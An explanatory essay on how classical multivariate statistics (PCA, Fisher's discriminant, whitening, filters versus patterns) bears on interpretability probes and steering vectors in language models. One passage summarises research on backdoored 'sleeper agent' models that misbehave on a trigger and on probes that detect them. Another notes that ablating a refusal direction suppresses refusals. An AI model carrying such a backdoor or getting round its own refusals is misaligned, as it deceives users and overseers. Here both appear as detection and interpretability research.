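# What classical multivariate statistics already knows about finding directions in activation space

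## Activations, directions and covariance

Multivariate statistics deals with objects that have many measurements each, such as a pupil with marks in six subjects or a flower with the length and width of its petals. Its main tools date from before 1940. Charles Spearman founded factor analysis in 1904 to explain why pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, and Louis Thurstone extended it to several hidden factors in the 1930s. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. In 1936 Hotelling added canonical correlation, for comparing two sets of measurements, and Ronald Fisher published the linear discriminant, which he used to tell species of iris apart by a weighted sum of their measurements. *R. A. Fisher and multivariate analysis* (Anderson, 1996) reviews Fisher's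 share of this work.

A neural network yields measurements too, thousands of them at every layer for every word it processes. Interpretability researchers use these numbers to try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its output, and most of their tools are related to the methods above. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts that Jeffrey Elman ran PCA on the hidden states of a small recurrent network as early as 1991. Statisticians learned how these methods fail by working on data such as exam marks and flower measurements, but the same algebra applies to activations.

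### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network has a list of d numbers for each token position, called the activation. The smallest GPT-2 model has d = 768, Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, and much of the published work falls in or near that range. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total called the residual stream. The stream starts as a vector for the token itself, and every component of every layer adds its output to it.

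An activation h is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a unit vector v in that space. The projection vᵀh, which is the sum of the products of matching entries of v and h, measures how far h lies along v.

The network's architecture partly explains why a concept would lie along a direction rather than in one of the d numbers. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron in an MLP block adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution always falls on the same line. Later components begin by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix, which amounts to taking projections. The network also computes the same thing if the stream's coordinate axes are rotated and the weights adjusted to match, so there is no particular reason for a concept to lie along one of those axes.

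The rest of the answer is empirical, and the evidence is less consistent. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Many such findings are now grouped under the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out how much depends on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, got 75% on one set of analogies of this kind and under 30% on a larger one. For a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% on the same network when the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours".

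In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength. Days of the week are a counterexample, since some models arrange them on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is that some concepts have directions. Lee and colleagues criticise it as a scientific claim because no counterexample could refute it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushes a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each produce one task but whose sum produces an unrelated one. These vectors show that a network's response to movement along a line need not be simple, but Hewitt optimised them for this purpose, so they don't show that ordinary concept directions behave the same way.

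There is also the matter of room. Under the superposition hypothesis a network has far more concepts than dimensions and stores them along overlapping directions that are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional space has plenty of those: the cosine between two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. (It follows that finding two concept directions at nearly right angles is weak evidence of anything.)

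Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that first popularized the idea. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. If these papers are right, researchers will need fewer trained tools to find directions. The statistics of directions will stay the same, because each neuron writes a vector to the residual stream.

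### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a linear classifier. A researcher collects labelled activations (from true and false statements, say) and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score wᵀh + b is high for one label and low for the other. Labelled sets range from tens of examples to thousands. High accuracy on new examples means the label can be read from the activation.

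While the model runs, steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is usually a difference of means. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over requests it refuses and subtracted the average over requests it answers. Adding the resulting vector causes refusals, and removing the component of h along it suppresses them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns h into a code z, a list of strengths with a few non-zero entries, and its decoder multiplies z by a dictionary D to rebuild the activation. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

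‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared rebuilding error and the second adds up the absolute strengths, with λ as the price of using them. Each column of D is a feature. Barez and colleagues list dictionaries four to eight times as long as the activation as standard for middle layers, so d = 4,096 gives 16,384 to 32,768 features. A common variant drops the penalty and allows a fixed number of active features, usually between 32 and 150. Training runs use up to billions of tokens. For all that expense, SAEs often do worse than simple linear baselines, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes.

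### Covariance and its two parts

All of these tools depend on how activations vary. Let m be the mean activation. The total covariance T is a d × d table whose entry (i, j) is the average of (hᵢ − mᵢ)(hⱼ − mⱼ). The variance along any direction v can be computed from T as vᵀTv.

Now suppose the activations fall into classes, where class k has its own mean mₖ and makes up a share pₖ of the data. Each deviation from the overall mean splits in two:

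h − m = (h − mₖ) + (mₖ − m).

Multiply this vector by its own transpose and average over the data. The cross terms vanish, because within a class the deviations from the class mean average to zero. What remains is

T = W + B,

where W, the within-class covariance, averages (h − mₖ)(h − mₖ)ᵀ and B adds up pₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ over the classes. Stanford University's *Discriminant analysis*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same split along a single direction; Fisher's criterion picks the direction in which B is largest relative to W.

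If two classes make up proportions p and 1 − p of the data and their means differ by δ, the second part simplifies to B = p(1 − p)δδᵀ, so the classes add variance only along δ. The amount scales with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a concept present in half the examples and 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, for one present in 1% of them. The same concept with the same direction can therefore dominate T in a balanced dataset and contribute almost nothing to it in ordinary text, where it is rare.

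### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose d = 2 and the two classes are equally common. Each class is a cigar-shaped cloud of points, tilted at 45 degrees, with standard deviation 3 along its length and 1 across it. The clouds lie side by side and overlap, with means 2 apart.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. W has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The gap between the means adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the variance across the cigars, so T has eigenvalues 9 and 2. PCA takes the eigenvectors of T in order of eigenvalue, largest first. Here the first principal component runs along the cigars and accounts for 9/11 of the variance, or 82%. Both classes have the same distribution on it, so its AUROC as a detector of class is 0.5. AUROC is the probability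 that a random member of one class outscores a random member of the other. The second component has the other 18% of the variance and all of the information about class, and its AUROC is 0.92 if the clouds are Gaussian.

Whitening transforms the data so that a chosen covariance matrix becomes the identity. It rotates the axes to line up with the cigars, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening with W divides by 3 along the cigars and by 1 across them, so they become discs of standard deviation 1 with means still 2 apart. Whitening with T divides by 3 and by √2, which shrinks the gap between the means to 1.41 and the standard deviation across each cigar to 0.71, so the ratio is still 2. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (2025) states the general rule that whitening leaves the standardised distance between group means unchanged.

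Whitening changes the angles between directions. The two original coordinate axes were at 90 degrees, and after whitening with W they are at 143. The cosine similarity between two concept directions therefore depends on the coordinates used to compute it. Lee and colleagues relay a warning to researchers who rely on right angles between concepts: whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. There is also more than one way to whiten. A round cloud stays round under any rotation, so the covariance alone doesn't determine the final orientation. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) uses the symmetric inverse square root of the covariance as the standard choice and notes that a rotation remains free.

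A change of coordinates also affects differences of means and probe weights differently, even though a computer stores both as vectors of the same length, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we multiply one coordinate of every activation by ten, the matching entry of a difference of means grows tenfold, but the matching entry of a probe's weights has to shrink tenfold to keep the score wᵀh the same. So a direction that reads a concept and a direction that moves it are different kinds of object, and treating one as the other requires an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles. Computing a difference of means doesn't require this assumption, but PCA does, because the direction of greatest variance depends on the units.

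### Three ways a direction can mislead

**The sample is too small.** For d = 4,096, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 200 labelled examples in two classes determine the within-class spread in at most 198 dimensions. Sampling noise also affects a plain difference of means. Suppose W is the identity and the true difference has length 2, as in the picture after whitening. With n examples per class, sampling noise adds a random vector with an average squared length of 2d/n. At n = 50, the noise has length about 12.8, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.15. The cosine rises to 0.84 at n = 5,000 and 0.98 at n = 50,000. More data fixes the problem in every case, and fewer examples are needed when the classes are further apart.

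A model is **not identifiable** when different answers fit equally well however much data there is. For example, if the data come from a perfectly round distribution, every direction is an equally good principal component. Any finite sample will still have a slightly longest axis, which PCA reports, but the next sample will give a different one, even with a billion points. Factor models have the same problem because rotating the factors doesn't change the fit.

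A transformer's attention layers compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors through their dot products. Yao and colleagues note that, in the basic design, multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the network's output unchanged. The angles between queries can change, so they depend on which of these equivalent versions of the network one uses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a theorem that limits this ambiguity: under certain conditions, linear properties hold in either all or none of the models that produce the same output distribution.

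**The measured quantity differs from the one in the claim.** In the cigar picture, a million points would fix the first principal component almost perfectly, but it would still have nothing to do with class. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) provide a more realistic case. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, and took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projection onto that direction picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. This result supports the claim that the score flags triggered prompts in these models, but it doesn't show that the models use this direction to decide to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that activations from triggered and untriggered prompts lie so far apart that many directions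 would separate them.

Closing that gap requires a different measurement rather than more examples of the same kind. Claims about what a model uses are usually tested by intervention, such as removing the component along the direction and checking whether behaviour changes. A null result is inconclusive, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Repeating the analysis on different samples helps to distinguish these problems. If the samples are too small, the estimated direction varies between them, but varies less as they grow. If the model is not identifiable, the direction can keep varying at any sample size. If the analysis addresses the wrong question but estimates the answer well, the direction stays the same, so stability tests can't detect the problem.

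## Fisher's discriminant and the difference of means

In the picture of the two cigar-shaped clouds, the gap between the means ran straight across the cigars, so the difference of means was also the direction that best separated the classes. Usually the gap runs at a slant to the clouds, and the best separating direction differs from the difference of means. Fisher solved for the best direction in 1936. Interpretability researchers use both directions and, unlike Fisher, also have to decide which one to add to an activation to change what a model does.

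For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes in two dimensions have means that differ only in the first coordinate, by δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so W has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

### Fisher's criterion

Suppose we score each activation as wᵀh. The average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀδ, and the variance of the score within a class is wᵀWw. Fisher looked for the weights that make the gap large compared with the spread, which means maximising

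J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀWw).

Whitening solves this in two lines. Put u = W^(1/2)w, and the criterion becomes (uᵀW^(−1/2)δ)² / (uᵀu). For a fixed length of u, this is largest when u points along W^(−1/2)δ, which is the difference of means in whitened coordinates. Converting back gives

w ∝ W⁻¹δ, with J = δᵀW⁻¹δ.

In the example, Fisher's direction W⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). The square root of J is the gap between the classes' mean scores in within-class standard deviations. It is 1 for the difference of means and 1.67 for Fisher's direction. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(√J/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so using Fisher's direction raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

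All of that improvement comes from the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself because the classes are identically distributed on it. The two coordinates share noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.36 while the gap between the class means stays at 1. Psychologists call such a measurement a suppressor variable, a term that goes back to Paul Horst in 1941. For example, fast readers may do better on a written test of mechanical skill even if reading speed has nothing to do with being a good mechanic. An employer who subtracts a suitable multiple of reading speed from the test score will then predict mechanical skill better.

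Fisher's direction and the difference of means δ coincide only when δ is an eigenvector of W, as it was for the cigar-shaped clouds. This is always true for a round cloud, because every direction is an eigenvector of its W.

Fisher's criterion involves only means and covariances, so anyone can apply it to data of any shape. A stronger claim holds if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at h is then

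log p₁(h)/p₀(h) = δᵀW⁻¹h + constant,

because the quadratic terms are the same for both classes and cancel. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error rate, compares this quantity with a threshold. No other score has a higher AUROC, whether linear or not. The formula also implies that the probability of class 1 is a logistic function of a linear score, which is exactly the model that logistic regression fits. With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore finds the same direction.

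If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain and the best boundary is curved. If the classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, δ is zero and there is no Fisher direction, although a quadratic classifier may separate them well.

Real probes also depart from the ideal because researchers usually penalise large weights. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the effect of a squared penalty is easy to work out. At the optimum a multiple of δ has to balance a multiple of Ww plus a multiple of w, so the weights are proportional to (W + cI)⁻¹δ for some positive c, where I is the identity matrix. As the penalty grows, the probe swings from Fisher's direction towards the difference of means. "Logistic regression" can therefore refer to quite different directions, depending on a setting that many papers mention only in an appendix. (With fewer examples than dimensions there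 are further problems, which belong to the next section.)

### Mass-mean probing

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave both directions a new name. They trained probes on Llama-2 models reading simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They argued that when truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. The resulting weights classify statements well but give a misleading estimate of the truth direction.

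Their alternative, mass-mean probing, comes in two forms. The plain probe passes δᵀh through a logistic function. The corrected one does the same with δᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting from each the mean of its own class. That is the definition of W, so the corrected weights are W⁻¹δ, Fisher's discriminant. Marks and Tegmark point this out themselves and cite Fisher's 1936 paper. They also describe the corrected probe as a difference of means after whitening, and they prove in an appendix that it agrees with logistic regression for Gaussian classes. (Their statement of the theorem fixes the weights at unit length, which strictly speaking shifts the direction; without that constraint it is exact.)

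They used the corrected form only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and the plain form otherwise. The example shows why this is sensible. Fisher's weights (1, −0.8) rely on the two coordinates sharing noise. If the covariance drops from 0.8 to 0 on new data, the AUROC of those weights falls to 0.71, and if it becomes −0.8, the AUROC falls to 0.66. The difference of means stays at 0.76 because it ignores the second coordinate. Fisher's weights have a higher AUROC than the difference of means only while the covariance is above 0.4.

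On other datasets, the plain mass-mean probe was about as accurate as logistic regression for the 13B and 70B models and worse for the 7B one. The more striking result came when Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the model's activations at the end of a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, and measured how much its verdict changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones. For the 13B model and probes trained on city statements, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77. For changes from true to false, the scores were 0.19 and 0.90. Averaged over the two kinds of change, the mass-mean direction scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model and truth dataset. For the 70B model the margins were much smaller, and with city statements logistic regression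 scored slightly higher.

This comparison is flawed because the pushes differed in length as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. This makes the push as long as δ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between δ and the probe's direction, so a wider angle gives a shorter push. In the two-dimensional example, the push along Fisher's direction is 0.78 times as long as the push along the difference of means. Some of the advantage of the difference of means may therefore come from its longer push.

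Marks and Tegmark also found that a difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 when they used it to change the 13B model's verdicts, even though it classified truth poorly on many of their datasets. They left the reason open, but suggested that it could be the strong correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95).

Both directions remain in use. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares mass-mean probes with support vector machines and logistic regression. It classes mass-mean as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression as "statistics-based", but this distinction disappears for the corrected form of mass-mean when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists the difference of means among current steering methods.

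### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met the same ambiguity when they began training classifiers on recordings from many electrodes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two channels. One picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Anyone who took large weights as a sign of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that it is in both channels, and a surgeon who relied on that conclusion could operate in the wrong place.

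The misleading weight doesn't have to be negative or smaller than the others. In another of their examples, the class means differ by (3, 0) and, given the covariance, the best weights are (1, 2). The channel with no information about class gets twice the weight of the informative one. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the informative channel, 0.04 for the other, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

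Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and contrast them with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter depends on the noise as well as the signal because it has to cancel the noise. Multiplying a filter w by the total covariance T gives its pattern. Entry i of Tw is the covariance between coordinate i and the score wᵀh, so it measures how that coordinate changes with the score.

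For Fisher's filter, the pattern is the difference of means. The proof uses the split of the total covariance from the previous section, T = W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the share of one class:

TW⁻¹δ = δ + p(1 − p)δ(δᵀW⁻¹δ) = [1 + p(1 − p)δᵀW⁻¹δ] δ.

The bracket is a positive number, so the result points along δ. In the example, T has rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which has no weight on the second coordinate. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian data. It also shows that T⁻¹δ points the same way as W⁻¹δ, so inverting either covariance gives Fisher's direction.

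In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far apart filter and pattern are for 150 language-model probes. They let a model reason step by step, took the activation at each token it generated, and inserted that activation into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run produced the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a logistic probe to predict this label for each of 25 tasks, at three layers in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

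The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The 0.99 reveals little about language models, since the algebra guarantees a cosine of exactly 1 for Fisher's filter on any dataset, and these probes were evidently close to Fisher's filter. The small cosines are more informative because they depend on the shape of the distribution of activations, and they show that these probes' weights mostly cancel noise.

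The weights were also less reproducible. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between these two versions was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means. This is expected, because inverting a covariance matrix magnifies errors along directions in which the data barely vary.

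Mehrafarin and Konstas cite Haufe and colleagues as their reason for building steering directions from means rather than probe weights, so the lesson from brain imaging did reach interpretability research. But Haufe and colleagues were concerned with locating a signal, which is a different problem from steering.

### Probing and steering at the same side effect

The fullest comparison so far is by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Instead of comparing one probe with one difference of means, they tested a whole range of directions between the two:

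w_λ ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹δ.

This approaches the difference of means as λ grows and, if W has an inverse, Fisher's direction as λ shrinks towards zero. Sadeghi and Becker's W had no inverse, because they had fewer examples than dimensions. The family is a form of regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 1989 and which they cite. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another. In the two-dimensional example τ = 1, and setting λ = τ gives the direction (1, −0.4), with an AUROC of 0.84. The ridge term λI only makes the probe worse in that example, because W is known exactly, but some ridge improves the probe when W is a poor estimate.

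Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little under halfway up. For truthfulness they used 5,882 answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and for sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed the directions on about half of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

To steer the model, they added each direction to the activation with a strength proportional to the activation's length. A stronger push usually has a larger effect on everything, so they compared the directions at strengths that produced the same small side effect. They measured this side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They measured the steering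 effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one or, for sentiment, the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means scored between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the difference of means scored 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. It was nearly useless as a detector, yet adding it changed the model's behaviour.

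How well the best probe steers compared with the difference of means depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means. No intermediate direction beat the difference of means by the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance, although one in Qwen beat it by 9.6%. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the test data did 27–56% better on the other half.

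The sentiment result, an apparent exception to the rule that patterns are for steering, depended heavily on the choice of texts. The probe used activations from the first 120 words of a review, whereas the steering prompt consisted of the first 24 words and the phrase about the experience. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control in which the probe used activations from the steering prompt itself. For truthfulness, the control removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference of means. "Selected" refers to the direction that steered best on one half of the test data, with its effect measured on the other half.

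| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Selected, original texts | Selected, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
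| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. But for truthfulness in Gemma, even the direction at λ = τ now beats the difference of means by 30%. This is mostly because the difference of means became less effective there, with its effect falling from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction. So the difference of means does not always steer best. But in all six combinations, with either set of texts, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

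Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model and found the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means didn't steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the range of near-best probes did not overlap the range of near-best steering directions. When they rotated the activation towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it, the order held in the four cases where rotation could reach the required side effect. These results cover three models of moderate size and two concepts, with a single dataset for truthfulness.

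The probe and the difference of means differed less for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for it from PopQA, a set of factual questions of varying obscurity, by contrasting the questions a model never got right in six attempts with those it got right at least once. The probe steered 73–100% as strongly as the difference of means, measured by how often it turned wrong answers that varied between attempts into "I don't know". The difference of means raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model's wrong answer varied, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

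### Carrying directions from one model to another

Filters and patterns also transform differently under a change of coordinates. Yao and colleagues made this point about rescaling a single model, and it matters just as much between models. Suppose a linear map M, plus an offset, approximately converts the activations of model A into those of model B. A displacement v in A becomes Mv in B. A probe w transforms differently because it computes a score, wᵀh, from the activations h. If N is the map from B back to A, then wᵀh in A corresponds to (Nᵀw)ᵀh in B, so the probe becomes Nᵀw.

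Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between their three models on 12,800 pieces of neutral text and moved each direction by its own rule. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The differences of means kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The probe kept more than the difference of means in 11 of 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

This result is easy to overstate. An AUROC near 1 hardly drops when the underlying separation does. The probes kept 65–79% of that separation when it is measured in standard deviations, which is more than steering kept in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so they may account for some of the loss in steering. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

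The experiment does show that the rules are not interchangeable. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for displacements kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86–91% by the correct rule. Gemma's difference of means had 62–81% of the effect of the other two models' own differences of means when it was moved into those models as a displacement, and almost no effect when it was moved as if it were a probe.

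### From pattern to steering

The usual argument for steering with the difference of means is that activations move in this direction when the concept changes. Im and Li (2025) formalize this as a theorem in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They take pairs of texts, one showing a behaviour and one not, and ask which constant vector v, added to the negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner on average. If D is the positive activation minus the negative one, the average of ‖D − v‖² is the variance of D, which does not depend on v, plus the squared distance between v and the mean of D. The best v is therefore the mean difference.

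This theorem restates the fact that the mean minimises squared error. Im and Li do not mention that the answer is the same under any other quadratic measure of distance, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The theorem guarantees that steered activations land near the positive ones on average. But it doesn't involve the model's output, so we can't use it to predict how the network responds to them.

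Im and Li tested the response to steering across seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the difference of means steered better than a logistic classifier's direction every time. For accepting correction, the model chose the desired answer 90% of the time with the difference of means and 82% with the classifier's direction. For self-awareness, the figures were 80% and 36%. As with Marks and Tegmark, vector length complicates the comparison. Im and Li note that the classifier's vector can be much too short, and they tried multipliers only up to 3.

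A little more algebra shows what the argument leaves out. For a small push v, the behaviour changes by about gᵀv, where g is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the activation. The side effect grows as vᵀFv for some matrix F, which describes how sensitive the model's other predictions are to movement in each direction. To get the most behaviour for a given side effect, we maximise

(gᵀv)² / (vᵀFv).

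This has the same form as Fisher's criterion, so the solution is v ∝ F⁻¹g. Both g and F depend on the layers above the activation, and the covariance of the activations doesn't determine either one.

The difference of means is the best push only if F⁻¹g is proportional to δ. This holds, for example, if the later layers read the concept with Fisher's filter, so that g ∝ W⁻¹δ, and are least sensitive in the directions where activations normally vary most, with F ∝ W⁻¹. Both conditions are plausible for a well-trained network, but neither follows from statistics. If the network read the concept with Fisher's filter but was equally sensitive in all directions, the best push would be along the filter. In the example, a step of length 1 changes the score (1, −0.8)ᵀh by 1.28 along the filter and by 1 along the difference of means.

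At the last layer, g and F can be computed from the model's weights. A language model scores each word by taking the dot product of the final activation with that word's output vector. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" can therefore serve as a filter that reads a concept from the activation. In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch defined a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They proved that it converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction for steering it. Their proposed version multiplies the reading direction by the inverse covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary.

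This is F⁻¹g in a special case. When the side effect is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, F at the last layer is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. It equals Park, Choe and Veitch's matrix if all words are equally likely. But real predictions concentrate on a few words, and most steering is done in middle layers, where the formula doesn't directly apply. Still, their approach measures length by what the model does with an activation, which the difference of means doesn't take into account. Sadeghi and Becker started from the causal inner product and asked whether a single direction could serve both purposes in ordinary coordinates.

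Their data allow a rough check on g. Suppose that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along δ, the difference of means. Then the effect of pushing along any direction, relative to pushing along δ, is its cosine with δ times the relative strength of push that the limit on side effects permits. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25–0.46 and the permitted push was only 1.3–1.5 times as strong. The predictions matched the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 over the 14 directions tested, but were less accurate about the size of the effects. For truthfulness in Gemma at λ = τ, the predicted effect was 0.33 times that of δ, while Sadeghi and Becker measured 0.64, so movement perpendicular to δ must sometimes matter too.

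The same experiments also show that adding a pattern can have little effect on which answer the model prefers. At layer 28 of Llama's 32, the activations of true and false answers still differed, and a truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.94. But adding the difference of means there moved the answer margin by only 0.011, compared with 0.333 at layer 14, even though the permitted side effect was several times larger at layer 28.

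Steering a model along the difference of means can even have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.0. But adding more of that direction made the model decline less often and make up more answers, the opposite of what we would expect if the model used the direction to decide when to decline. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction promotes a mixture of words that suggested differences in how the questions were built. A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, and with 50 questions of each kind, some of that may be accidental.

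Some evidence suggests that the shape of the data can indicate where steering will be reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering with the difference of means was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along that direction, and for those whose pairwise differences pointed in similar directions. These are tendencies across behaviours in one model. In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness steered the model even though it separated the classes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60.

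## Too few examples: separating classes by chance

Fisher's formula treats the class means and the within-class covariance as known. Researchers have to estimate them, often from a few hundred activations with thousands of entries each. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. An estimated direction can also be mostly noise and still classify new examples fairly well.

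### Cover's counting formula

Suppose we have N points in d dimensions and label each one + or −. There are 2^N possible labellings. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of them a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The formula holds wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent.

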